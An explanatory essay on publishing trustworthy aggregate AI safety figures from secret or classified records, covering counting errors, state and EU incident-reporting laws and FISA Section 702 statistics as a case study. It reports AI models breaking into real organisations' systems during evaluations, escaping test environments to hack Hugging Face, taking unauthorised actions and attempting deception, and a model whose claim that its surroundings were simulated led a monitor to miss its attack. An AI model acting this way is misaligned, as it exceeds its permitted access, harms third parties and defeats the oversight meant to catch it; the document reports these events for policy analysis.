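# Publishing trustworthy aggregate safety figures about AI systems from secret or classified data

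## What a safety figure from secret data is, and how it can fail

An aggregate safety figure is a count, rate or average computed from many records of how an AI system behaved and published without those records. Developers release such figures about their own models, and a government agency could do the same for the systems it runs. The publisher (the developer or agency that holds the records) often has a good reason to withhold them, but readers then cannot calculate the figure themselves.

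Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, gives a typical safety figure from secret data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking exercise. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others to protect the organisations Claude had attacked.

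Six weeks later the figure had changed. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its first search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Staff discovered them in August while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and no other case of similar or worse severity turned up.

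Nothing suggests that the July figure was dishonest. Anthropic found and corrected the mistake itself, but nobody outside the company could have found it. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had asked for the logs in August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released them and had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident a week later.

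### What publishers hide, and from whom

Four kinds of secret come up in records of AI behaviour, and each has a different audience to keep out.

Classified facts have to be kept from foreign governments, which in practice means from everyone without a security clearance, and often from cleared staff who work on something else. In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) expects such systems to remain highly classified, making outside evaluation difficult. Sometimes even a programme's existence is secret, so publishing a figure beside its name, even a zero, would disclose it.

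Trade secrets are easier to handle because they need to be hidden only from competitors, so a company can show them to an outsider who does not compete with it. METR saw a good deal of confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public saw much less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

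Personal data, such as users' conversations, poses another problem because the people in the records have a claim to privacy against almost everyone, including auditors and the developer's own employees. One way around this is to have software read the records. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic had Claude read a sample of conversations and answer a fixed set of questions written by outside researchers about each one.

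Another kind of secret is hazardous knowledge, the technical detail that would help someone build a weapon or break into a system. Marijan warns that too much openness about how a military system works could show an attacker how to poison its data or interfere with it. The publisher cannot tell in advance which readers would misuse such detail, so it has to withhold it from the general public. Some of this knowledge, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, stays dangerous, whereas a trade secret may be out of date in two years.

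A single record can contain several kinds of sensitive information. In the third of Anthropic's July incidents, an unreleased research model read credentials from a company's exposed web page and used them in an attack. The transcript contains the victim's private information, a method of attack, and model behaviour that competitors would like to know about. Clearing an auditor to see one of these does not mean the auditor should see the others.

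### An invented agency

The following example is invented so that all the numbers are known. An agency runs AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, step by step) in 12 classified programmes. Over a year, the agents complete 400,000 task runs. Reviewers confirm 36 unauthorised actions, in which an agent did something its permissions did not allow. Of these, 14 happened in one programme and 22 across the other 11.

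The agency wants to publish a rate. The numerator is the number of events (36 unauthorised actions) and the denominator is the total activity (400,000 runs), so the rate is 9 unauthorised actions per 100,000 runs. The agency does not want anyone to learn that a single programme accounts for 14 of the 36 actions.

*AI Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions in UK Cyber Tests* (Jungco, 2026) gives a real count of this sort, for agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. The actions included deception and attempts to plant malicious code. We can't tell whether that 19 is a better result than the agency's 36 without knowing how many runs each count came from. A vague denominator is nearly as bad as none. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored "tens of millions" of internal coding sessions over five months, with about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. That is 10 moderate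 alerts per 100,000 sessions if there were 10 million sessions, but only about 1 if there were 90 million. The numerator is uncertain too, because many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately provoking the models.

### Leaking and misleading

A published figure can fail in two ways, by letting readers work out a secret or by leading them to believe something false about the AI system.

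Leaks rarely come from one number. Suppose the agency publishes its total of 36, and a legislative committee separately releases the figure of 22 for the 11 programmes it oversees. Anyone can subtract to get 14 for the one programme the committee does not oversee, which is called differencing. Differencing is one case of the mosaic effect, in which facts that look harmless separately reveal a secret when combined. For example, if the agency's yearly total of runs jumped by 60,000 just after a contractor advertised for cleared staff in a particular town, an attentive foreign analyst could make a good guess at what had opened there.

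Guarding against one of these failures makes the other more likely. Each extra breakdown makes a figure easier to check, but also makes it easier to work out the secret data behind it. Heavy rounding protects the programmes, but it can also hide a year with poor safety results.

There are five ways for a figure to mislead, and they need separating because a remedy for one often does nothing for the next.

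The simplest failure is **wrong arithmetic**. A clerk might count one programme twice, or divide this year's events by last year's runs. Because readers can't check secret data, a mistake they would otherwise catch in minutes can go uncorrected for years.

**False records** make a figure wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. A programme manager who doesn't want to report an unauthorised action can log it as authorised. Records can also be false without any bad intent. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its own incidents, it found that the software would have missed the attack by the model Claude Mythos 5. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. A publisher that relied on that monitor for its count would have recorded a real attack as harmless.

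**Missing records** are harder to spot than wrong ones because there is no incorrect entry to find. Data are complete if they include every record that should be counted, and the data in Anthropic's July search were not complete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges. A count of classifier alerts for those months would have included none from that traffic, whatever people had typed.

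Even well-run reporting systems miss some events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. If the invented agency caught the same share of its unauthorised actions, its count of 36 would mean that about 40 had occurred.

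**A flattering definition** produces a figure that is true but answers a question chosen to suit the publisher. Publishers can choose among many definitions, since Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Their working definition includes near misses as well as events that did harm. An agency that counted only harm could report a figure considerably lower than its 36 without falsifying anything. Different definitions can produce vastly different counts. Two months after Anthropic announced its three incidents, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour. That total included failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so both numbers could be right.

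Publishers have the same freedom in choosing a denominator. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 4.3 per 100,000. Dividing the seven runs known by September by all 481 million transcripts gives about 1.5 per 100 million, mostly because the larger pool includes a lot of material unrelated to hacking exercises. Anthropic accurately presented the 481 million as the size of its search, but a publisher that wanted a tiny rate could have used it as the denominator.

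The wording of a figure can also make a result look better. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true value was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report. Both "less than two" and "about two" describe 1.97 fairly, but they give readers rather different impressions.

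**Publishing only when the news is good** is the last of the five, and probably the hardest to rule out from outside. The agency might compute its rate every quarter but release only the quarters that improved. This is a form of selective reporting, which also includes choosing definitions or periods after seeing which ones look best. A definition chosen before the results can also make a figure look better, but that isn't selective reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought somewhat better of the company after reading its August report, on the presumption that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader of the document cannot test.

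### What an honest count can tell

If the agency avoids all five, its figure of 36 describes exactly what happened that year. It is still only an estimate of how risky the agents are, because the same agents doing the same work for another year would produce a somewhat different number by chance.

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation is the square root of the expected count, so for 36 events it is 6, and two standard deviations either way gives roughly 24 to 48. The exact calculation, which allows for the distribution's lopsided shape, gives a 95% interval of about 25 to 50 events, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 12.5 per 100,000.

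This limits what the agency can honestly claim. If the count drops to 28 next year on the same number of runs, the fall of 8 equals the standard deviation of the difference between two such counts, √(36 + 28). Chance alone would often produce a change that large. Counts for single programmes are even less reliable. If the runs divide evenly, each programme has about 33,000. At the agency's average rate, it would average three unauthorised actions a year but have none in about one year in twenty.

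The interval also assumes that events are independent, and the 14 events in one programme cast doubt on that. If all 12 programmes were equally busy and equally risky, the chance that any of them would have 14 or more events would be well under one in ten thousand. Perhaps a single bad permission setting repeatedly caused problems for the agents. Something similar happened in Anthropic's July figure, where four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and attacked the same organisation. When events are clustered like this, an interval of 25 to 50 is too narrow.

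### The tools

Some methods guard against leaks. One is to publish a **band**, a range such as 0 to 499, in place of an exact count. This band would hide the agency's figure of 14, but it would also hide the difference between a year with 36 events and a year with 360.

**Differential privacy** adds random noise to a result, so that the agency might publish 33 or 41 instead of 36. The noise puts a mathematical limit on how much the result can depend on any one protected unit, which may be a task run, a person or a whole programme. A smaller value of a parameter called epsilon means more noise and more protection.

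**Secure multiparty computation** is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to each other. The 12 programmes could use it to compute the figure of 36 without revealing their individual counts to each other.

Other tools give readers reason to believe the figure. One is a **commitment**, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data that the publisher releases early. It reveals nothing about the records, but it will no longer match the data if anyone later changes a record.

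A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The agency could use one to prove that 36 is the correct total for the records it committed to. The proof would still be valid if some of those records were false.

A **secure enclave** is a sealed part of a processor that runs a known program and signs a statement of what it ran. Outsiders who trust the chip's maker can check the signature to confirm that the agreed program produced the total.

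**Cleared auditors** are outside checkers whom the publisher allows to see the secret records and publish conclusions about them. Unlike the cryptography, they can check whether a record is true and look for missing ones. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. How much readers can trust an auditor's conclusions depends on the terms of the audit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

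## What AI developers and agencies must publish and may withhold

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require companies by law to report serious AI safety incidents. The reports go to officials, and the public sees little of them. California also requires a state agency to produce a yearly anonymous summary of the confidential reports it receives, starting in January 2027. That summary could become the first legally required aggregate safety figure drawn from secret AI records, but the law does not specify most of the method.

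### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These duties do not include publishing counts or rates of what their models have actually done.

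Whether companies comply is already in dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although statements that were reasonable and made in good faith do not break this rule. A large developer that breaks the rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney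 General can sue. Publishing a deliberately flattering rate could therefore be illegal if the rate concerned catastrophic risk, but a developer that made an honest miscount would have a good defence if the search behind the count was reasonable.

Other information goes only to the government. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. Companies can file both incident reports and summaries through a confidential portal that is also open to the public,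 according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists can't obtain them that way.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, but only if either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

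In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state considered the incident below the law's reporting threshold. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta announced similar breakouts days later, and none of these incidents triggered the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The threshold was partly the result of a late amendment, listed in a California Assembly analysis of the bill, that limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

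### The yearly summary

Two laws together require the Office of Emergency Services to publish an aggregate report. SB 53 requires the office to "produce a report with anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since its previous report, and to send it to the Governor and the Legislature. The submission to the Legislature must follow the California Legislature's *Government Code section 9795*, which requires state agencies to post such reports on their own websites.

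The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits it from releasing. It can decide almost everything else, because SB 53 does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", or specify how to group incidents, how small a group the office may show, or even whether the report must contain a number. The numbers will probably be small, since few companies train models of this size and the law's definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong. If the report gave a total of two, a company that had reported one incident would learn there had been another, probably at a competitor.

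The office also could not calculate an incident rate from the reports alone, because developers don't have to state how many runs or users a model had. An incident report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event arose from internal use of a model.

The summary may also be incomplete, because it covers only incidents that the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public, and SB 53 sets no deadline for either. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it may amend the report but doesn't have to. If the office accepts a federal reporting rule as equivalent to California's, a developer could comply by following the federal rule without reporting to California. Its incidents would then be missing from the state's total unless federal officials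 passed them on.

Perhaps the most serious weakness is that the office does not have to say when it has left something out of its summary, although developers must say when they have redacted a public document. The office could omit an incident on national security grounds and publish a total that looks complete. One sentence saying that it had withheld some incidents would fix this in most cases, and SB 53 does not prevent the office from adding one.

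A California Assembly analysis describes an earlier, somewhat stronger draft of the bill, in which the Attorney General would publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of all critical incident and whistleblower reports. Under the final law, the Attorney General produces a separate summary covering only whistleblower reports. The whistleblower provisions also define a critical safety incident more broadly, so that unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if it only damages property. Readers should not add the two summaries together or expect them to match.

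It is unclear when the emergency office must publish its first report under SB 53. The office must produce reports "beginning" on 1 January 2027, whereas another department must report "on or before" that date.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They must contain the same four items as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so the office will have the same trouble calculating a rate. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that the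 office can also approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reporting. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reported that the office would issue annual public reports. She signed the final amendments three months later.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and also sets a 72-hour deadline. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York, and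 puts the law's maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also has rules on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But a compliance audit doesn't necessarily check counts, so a company could pass one and still publish a wrong safety figure.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the procedure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's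 role and the root cause. They must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research papers.

Europe's reports should therefore be more useful for an aggregate figure than the short statements California collects. A regulator could use them to sort incidents by cause, or to correct its count when an investigation changes the account of what happened. But the AI Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, so the public probably won't see them.

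### Defence and intelligence

None of these laws would make the invented agency publish its 36 unauthorised actions. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained a frontier model, and the agency only uses one. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

SB 53's requirements are less clear for a company that supplies the agency. The law excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but its categories for deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights don't depend on that definition. On a literal reading, a developer that lost control of its model in a federal programme would still have to tell California if someone was killed or injured. However, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body,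 so a secrecy clause in the contract could keep the incident out of California's total.

US federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but these leave out most national security work. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, limited the inventories to uses that are neither classified nor sensitive. In April 2025, guidance from the White House budget office excused the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory requirement. Outsiders therefore have no official list of programmes to check a published figure against, so they could not tell if the invented agency had counted 11 programmes instead of 12.

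Congress learns more than the public does. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees therefore learn which weapons are in use, but not their error rates. The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, is public and requires testing and review by senior officials, but the public gets no regular count of how often the systems fail in use.

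### Should reporting be compulsory?

A developer is usually the first to know that its model has broken into a computer system or helped someone plan an attack, but the government is better placed to warn other likely targets and to connect the event with intelligence it already holds. This is the strongest reason for compulsory reporting of national security threats. If disclosure is voluntary, the company with the most to lose decides when to tell officials and how much to tell them. A legal duty would also give every company the same definition of an incident, so that their counts could be meaningfully added together.

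The main objection is that a duty to report incidents can discourage companies from looking for them. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report and appears safer than a careful competitor.

One remedy is for the law to make monitoring compulsory as well. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, the company proposed requiring monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, warned that competitors might find the cost harder to absorb than OpenAI would. That is a reason to suspect OpenAI's motives, but the proposal would still close a gap.

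California may go further. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, not yet law, to expand incident reporting and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and lists how to sort that information among the design choices the state must make early.

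A compulsory system still misses events that companies cannot see or have no duty to report. The alternative is to combine compulsory reports of severe incidents with voluntary reports of near misses and a channel for citizens. Engineers may describe a near miss more freely when the report cannot lead to a fine, and users notice harms that never appear in a developer's logs. Wei and Heim treat who reports, whether they stay anonymous and whether harm must already have happened as separate design choices, so a regulator can set them differently for each channel. SB 53 already has some of these features, since it lets the public submit reports and encourages developers to report incidents involving models too small for the law to cover.

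Adding together reports from different channels can mislead, because a single event might produce reports from the developer, a customer and a journalist, and public reports can surge after press coverage even if the number of incidents hasn't changed. A regulator can avoid most of these problems by publishing each channel's figures separately and including only confirmed events in its main total. It then needs enough staff to confirm events and enough access to the developers' records.

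### Before computing anything

A publisher should start with its legal duty, which can settle part of the definition. A developer that reports to California must use SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It can also publish a broader count, as long as it labels the two clearly. The invented agency has no statutory definition to follow, so it must write one.

The publisher must also decide who the figure is for. The agency might give a cleared legislative committee the counts for all 12 programmes and the public only the rate of 9 per 100,000 runs. It should plan both releases together and agree with the committee what its members may say in public. Otherwise readers could subtract one disclosed figure from another and work out that one programme had 14 actions.

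Finally, someone must have the authority to approve the release. At a company this might be the chief lawyer, though a contract with a government customer could give that customer a veto. At the agency, each programme's head may control that programme's secrets without being cleared to see the other 11. The approver needs to see all 12 to judge what the total reveals. Executive Order 13526, the US order on classification, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts to guard against the mosaic effect, but forbids them to classify information to prevent embarrassment. The approver can therefore block the figure of 36 if it would expose a programme, but not because it is high.

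It is safer to get this approval before anyone calculates the rate, by having the approver agree to the definition, the period and the level of detail. An official who has already seen a bad rate may be too ready to accept security reasons for withholding it.

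## Fixing what is counted

The invented agency's choice of definition could change its published rate more than tenfold. The best public evidence of how much definitions matter comes from US intelligence agencies, which have published totals from classified surveillance records for more than a decade.

### The annual surveillance report

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, began releasing the totals in June 2014. Congress made much of the report compulsory through a series of laws beginning in 2015. The thirteenth edition, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), covers 2025 and explains its counting rules at length.

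Many of the figures concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies inevitably also collect messages from Americans who talk to those foreigners. Staff can then search the stored messages for a particular American by name, phone number or email address. ODNI calls such a search a "U.S. person query". The number of these queries matters in Congress because critics want the agencies to get a warrant before running one. The number doesn't measure how many Americans' communications the agencies hold.

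Suppose analysts have three email addresses belonging to Americans, and search for one three times, another twice and the third once. If they search the contents of messages, ODNI counts three, because it counts distinct search terms. If they search only metadata, such as who contacted whom, ODNI counts six, because it counts every use.

The rules also differ between agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) reports the terms it has approved for searching contents, even if nobody uses them, whereas the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center report the terms their staff actually used. ODNI adds the three counts together, which gave 7,724 terms for 2025, and acknowledges that the NSA's method probably makes the total slightly too high.

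The FBI can run many searches at once, as a "batch job", if they share a justification. If one search in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as U.S. person queries, partly so that its stricter rules for such queries cover the whole batch. A reader who didn't know this could easily conclude that the FBI had looked for 50 Americans when it had looked for one. One American with ten phone numbers and email addresses can also account for ten queries.

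Even the number of court orders depends on which office counts them. When a single order approves several surveillance programmes, ODNI counts it once, but the office that administers the federal courts counts each programme as a separate order in its report.

### The FBI's numbers

The law used to exempt the FBI from reporting how many queries it ran. ODNI published the counts anyway, starting with 2021. According to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, the FBI disclosed up to 3.4 million U.S. person queries for that year. The count for 2022 was around 200,000.

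The FBI then switched from counting every search to counting distinct search terms, as the CIA already did. The privacy group EPIC pointed out that the new method ignores repeat searches for the same term. ODNI handled the change well, publishing the figures under both methods side by side. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General also gives the older years' figures under the new method in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress had ordered.

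| Year to end of November | Every search | Distinct search terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 852,894 |
| 2021 | up to 3.4 million | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | around 200,000 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | not given | 57,094 |
| 2024 | not given | 5,518 |
| 2025 | not given | 7,413 |

Changing the method reduced the 2021 figure by about 13% but the 2022 figure by about 40%, so a reader couldn't have corrected the old figures with a single conversion factor. Someone had to go back to the records and recount. The recount also helps explain the apparent fall from around 200,000 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023. Roughly 80,000 of that drop came from the new method and 62,000 from the FBI searching for fewer terms.

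Most of the fall from 2021 to 2022 probably came from new FBI search settings and rules and an unusually high 2021 total, and had little to do with changes in whom agents chose to investigate. Until mid-2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some staff searched it without knowing. The FBI reversed that default in June and August 2021, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more. Most of the increase in 2021 came from batch jobs in one investigation, into foreign hackers who were attacking American infrastructure.

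Batches also help explain the later fall. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme, reported in its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that approved batch jobs dropped from 62 in the year to November 2023 to 13 the following year. Because a batch can turn one search for an American into dozens of counted queries, running fewer batches reduces the total number of queries by more than it reduces the number of Americans affected. The FBI also had to meet new legal requirements from April 2024, including approval from a lawyer or supervisor before almost any U.S. person query.

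The trend in the same series depends heavily on the baseline year. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet published while Congress was debating whether to renew the law, announced a 94% drop from 2022 to 2025. Comparing 2025 with 2024 gives a 34% rise, which ODNI described in its annual report as a slight increase. Starting from 2021 would have given a fall of more than 99%, so ODNI did not choose the most favorable baseline. The fact sheet also labels the figures as calendar years, although the FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

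### Searches that nobody counted

All these figures leave out an unknown number of searches. The FBI's main system for Section 702 data had an "advanced filter function" that let staff choose a foreign target's phone number or email address and list everyone in contact with it. They could then select one of these "participants" and read that person's communications. If the participant was American, this was equivalent to a U.S. person query, but the FBI treated it as sorting the results of an earlier search. The system didn't record each use, require a justification or check for a lawyer's approval.

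Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who oversee the FBI's searches, made the discovery. They don't have access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during reviews and training, and have periodically found functions that break the rules. They learned about this one in or around August 2024 and told the surveillance court. After several months of study, they concluded that selecting a participant was a query. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and rebuilt it to log each search and show the usual prompts. The lawyers approved the new version later that year, and the FBI turned the filter back on.

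Nobody can add the missing searches to the old totals. The National Security Division told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it lacked the historical data needed to check whether those searches had been lawful. Just Security concludes that the true numbers for 2024 and 2025 are unknown, and that the totals for earlier years may be incomplete too, since it is unclear how long the filter had been in use.

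The 2025 figure is especially hard to interpret. At the start of its reporting year, the FBI was not counting searches made with the filter. The filter was then off for a time, and the FBI reactivated it with proper logging before the year ended. Some of the increase from 5,518 to 7,413 could be searches that the FBI would not have counted a year earlier.

Other tools may have the same problem. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), citing press accounts of a still-classified court opinion from March 2026, reports that the FBI, NSA and CIA have used similar filters.

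### What the decline means

The government presents the falling numbers as evidence that its reforms worked. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General partly supports this claim. It found that the FBI had made all the changes to its search rules that Congress ordered in 2024, and that it appeared to have stopped the improper searches for Americans that were widespread a few years earlier. Those searches had included batch searches for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

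The office acknowledged that its review covered only one year, from April 2024 to April 2025, and so could not show whether the improvement would last. It also acknowledged that it had relied on the National Security Division's legal decisions instead of judging individual searches itself. Its findings therefore depend on the same reviewers who had not known about the filter until August 2024.

Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the office they feared the decline meant staff were avoiding searches they ought to make and could miss a threat. They blamed paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline, which some employees called "FISA jail". However, these views were mostly second-hand. None of the staff interviewed who ran searches said they were personally reluctant to do so.

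Critics reject the government's account of the decline. Just Security calls it "anything but a success story" because the totals are incomplete and because even a few thousand searches without warrants would be too many. The totals are certainly incomplete, but the change in defaults and the near-disappearance of batch jobs would both have cut the number of searches sharply, so at least part of the decline is probably real. The objection to searches without warrants is constitutional and doesn't depend on the count.

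The surveillance court was also impressed by the falling numbers. It wrote in April 2024 that the FBI's searches had become less intrusive, four months before the Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter.

### The 98.9% compliance rate

ODNI's fact sheet reports a compliance rate of 98.9% for U.S. person queries that the FBI had identified and the National Security Division had reviewed. The sheet does not give the number of queries or the dates they cover. It also states that officials review 100% of U.S. person queries, which can only be true of the ones the FBI has identified.

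The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reports a similar rate and gives the counts behind it. Justice Department lawyers reviewed about 9,089 labelled queries and found that 127 broke the rules, for a compliance rate of 98.6%. Only 68 of those failed the main legal test, which requires a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, so the rate on that test alone was 99.3%. Of the 68, 37 were typing errors, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked a sufficient factual basis. The other 59 broke procedural rules, mostly because staff had not obtained approval. A publisher could truthfully report either 98.6% or 99.3% as its compliance rate, so it would need to state which rules the rate covers.

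Searches through the old filter are in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the compliance rate, and including them could change it a lot. The National Security Division thought most had probably met the main legal test, because each narrowed a search staff had already made. But any that concerned Americans had probably broken the rules on approval, justification and record-keeping. If there were 1,000 of these during the review year and all broke a rule, the compliance rate would be about 89% instead of 98.6%. If there were as many of them as labelled queries, it would be about 49%. These counts are hypothetical, and nobody has the records to replace them with real ones.

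Labelling errors leave another gap. FBI staff decide whether each search concerns an American, and if they wrongly say no, the search is left out of both the count and the full review. In 2021, the lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, over 90% of which had been wrongly labelled as not concerning Americans. Accuracy has since improved. When the lawyers checked 11,165 searches with that label, they found 66 errors, or about 0.6%. One employee using outdated guidance made 37 of them. At that rate, about 600 of every 100,000 searches with that label would still be missing from the count, and the lawyers don't review every such search.

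An average can also mask a high failure rate in one office. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarised reviews of 17 FBI divisions, in which 0.9% of searches failed the main legal test. In one division, 46 of 396 searches (11.6%) failed.

The 98.9% rate is therefore good evidence that FBI staff usually follow the rules when they know they are making a U.S. person query, but it doesn't measure how often they follow the rules across all searches for Americans.

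### Writing a definition for AI

The invented agency recorded 36 completed unauthorised actions in 400,000 runs. Suppose its agents attempted 120 unauthorised actions, including those 36, and 9 of the 36 did harm. The agency could publish any of three rates. The intervals below again assume that the events are independent.

| What the agency counts | Events | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
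|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 2.25 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| Completed actions | 36 | 9 | 6.3 to 12.5 |
| Attempted actions | 120 | 30 | 24.9 to 35.9 |

An agency that wanted to look safe would publish 2.25, and a critic would quote 30. Harmful actions matter most to the public, but there are so few that the rate could double by chance. Attempts are a better measure of the agents' behaviour. If next year's agents again attempted 120 unauthorised actions but completed only 12, the safeguards would have improved but the agents' behaviour would not. Publishing all three numbers would make this clear, though each extra number would reveal more about the secret programmes.

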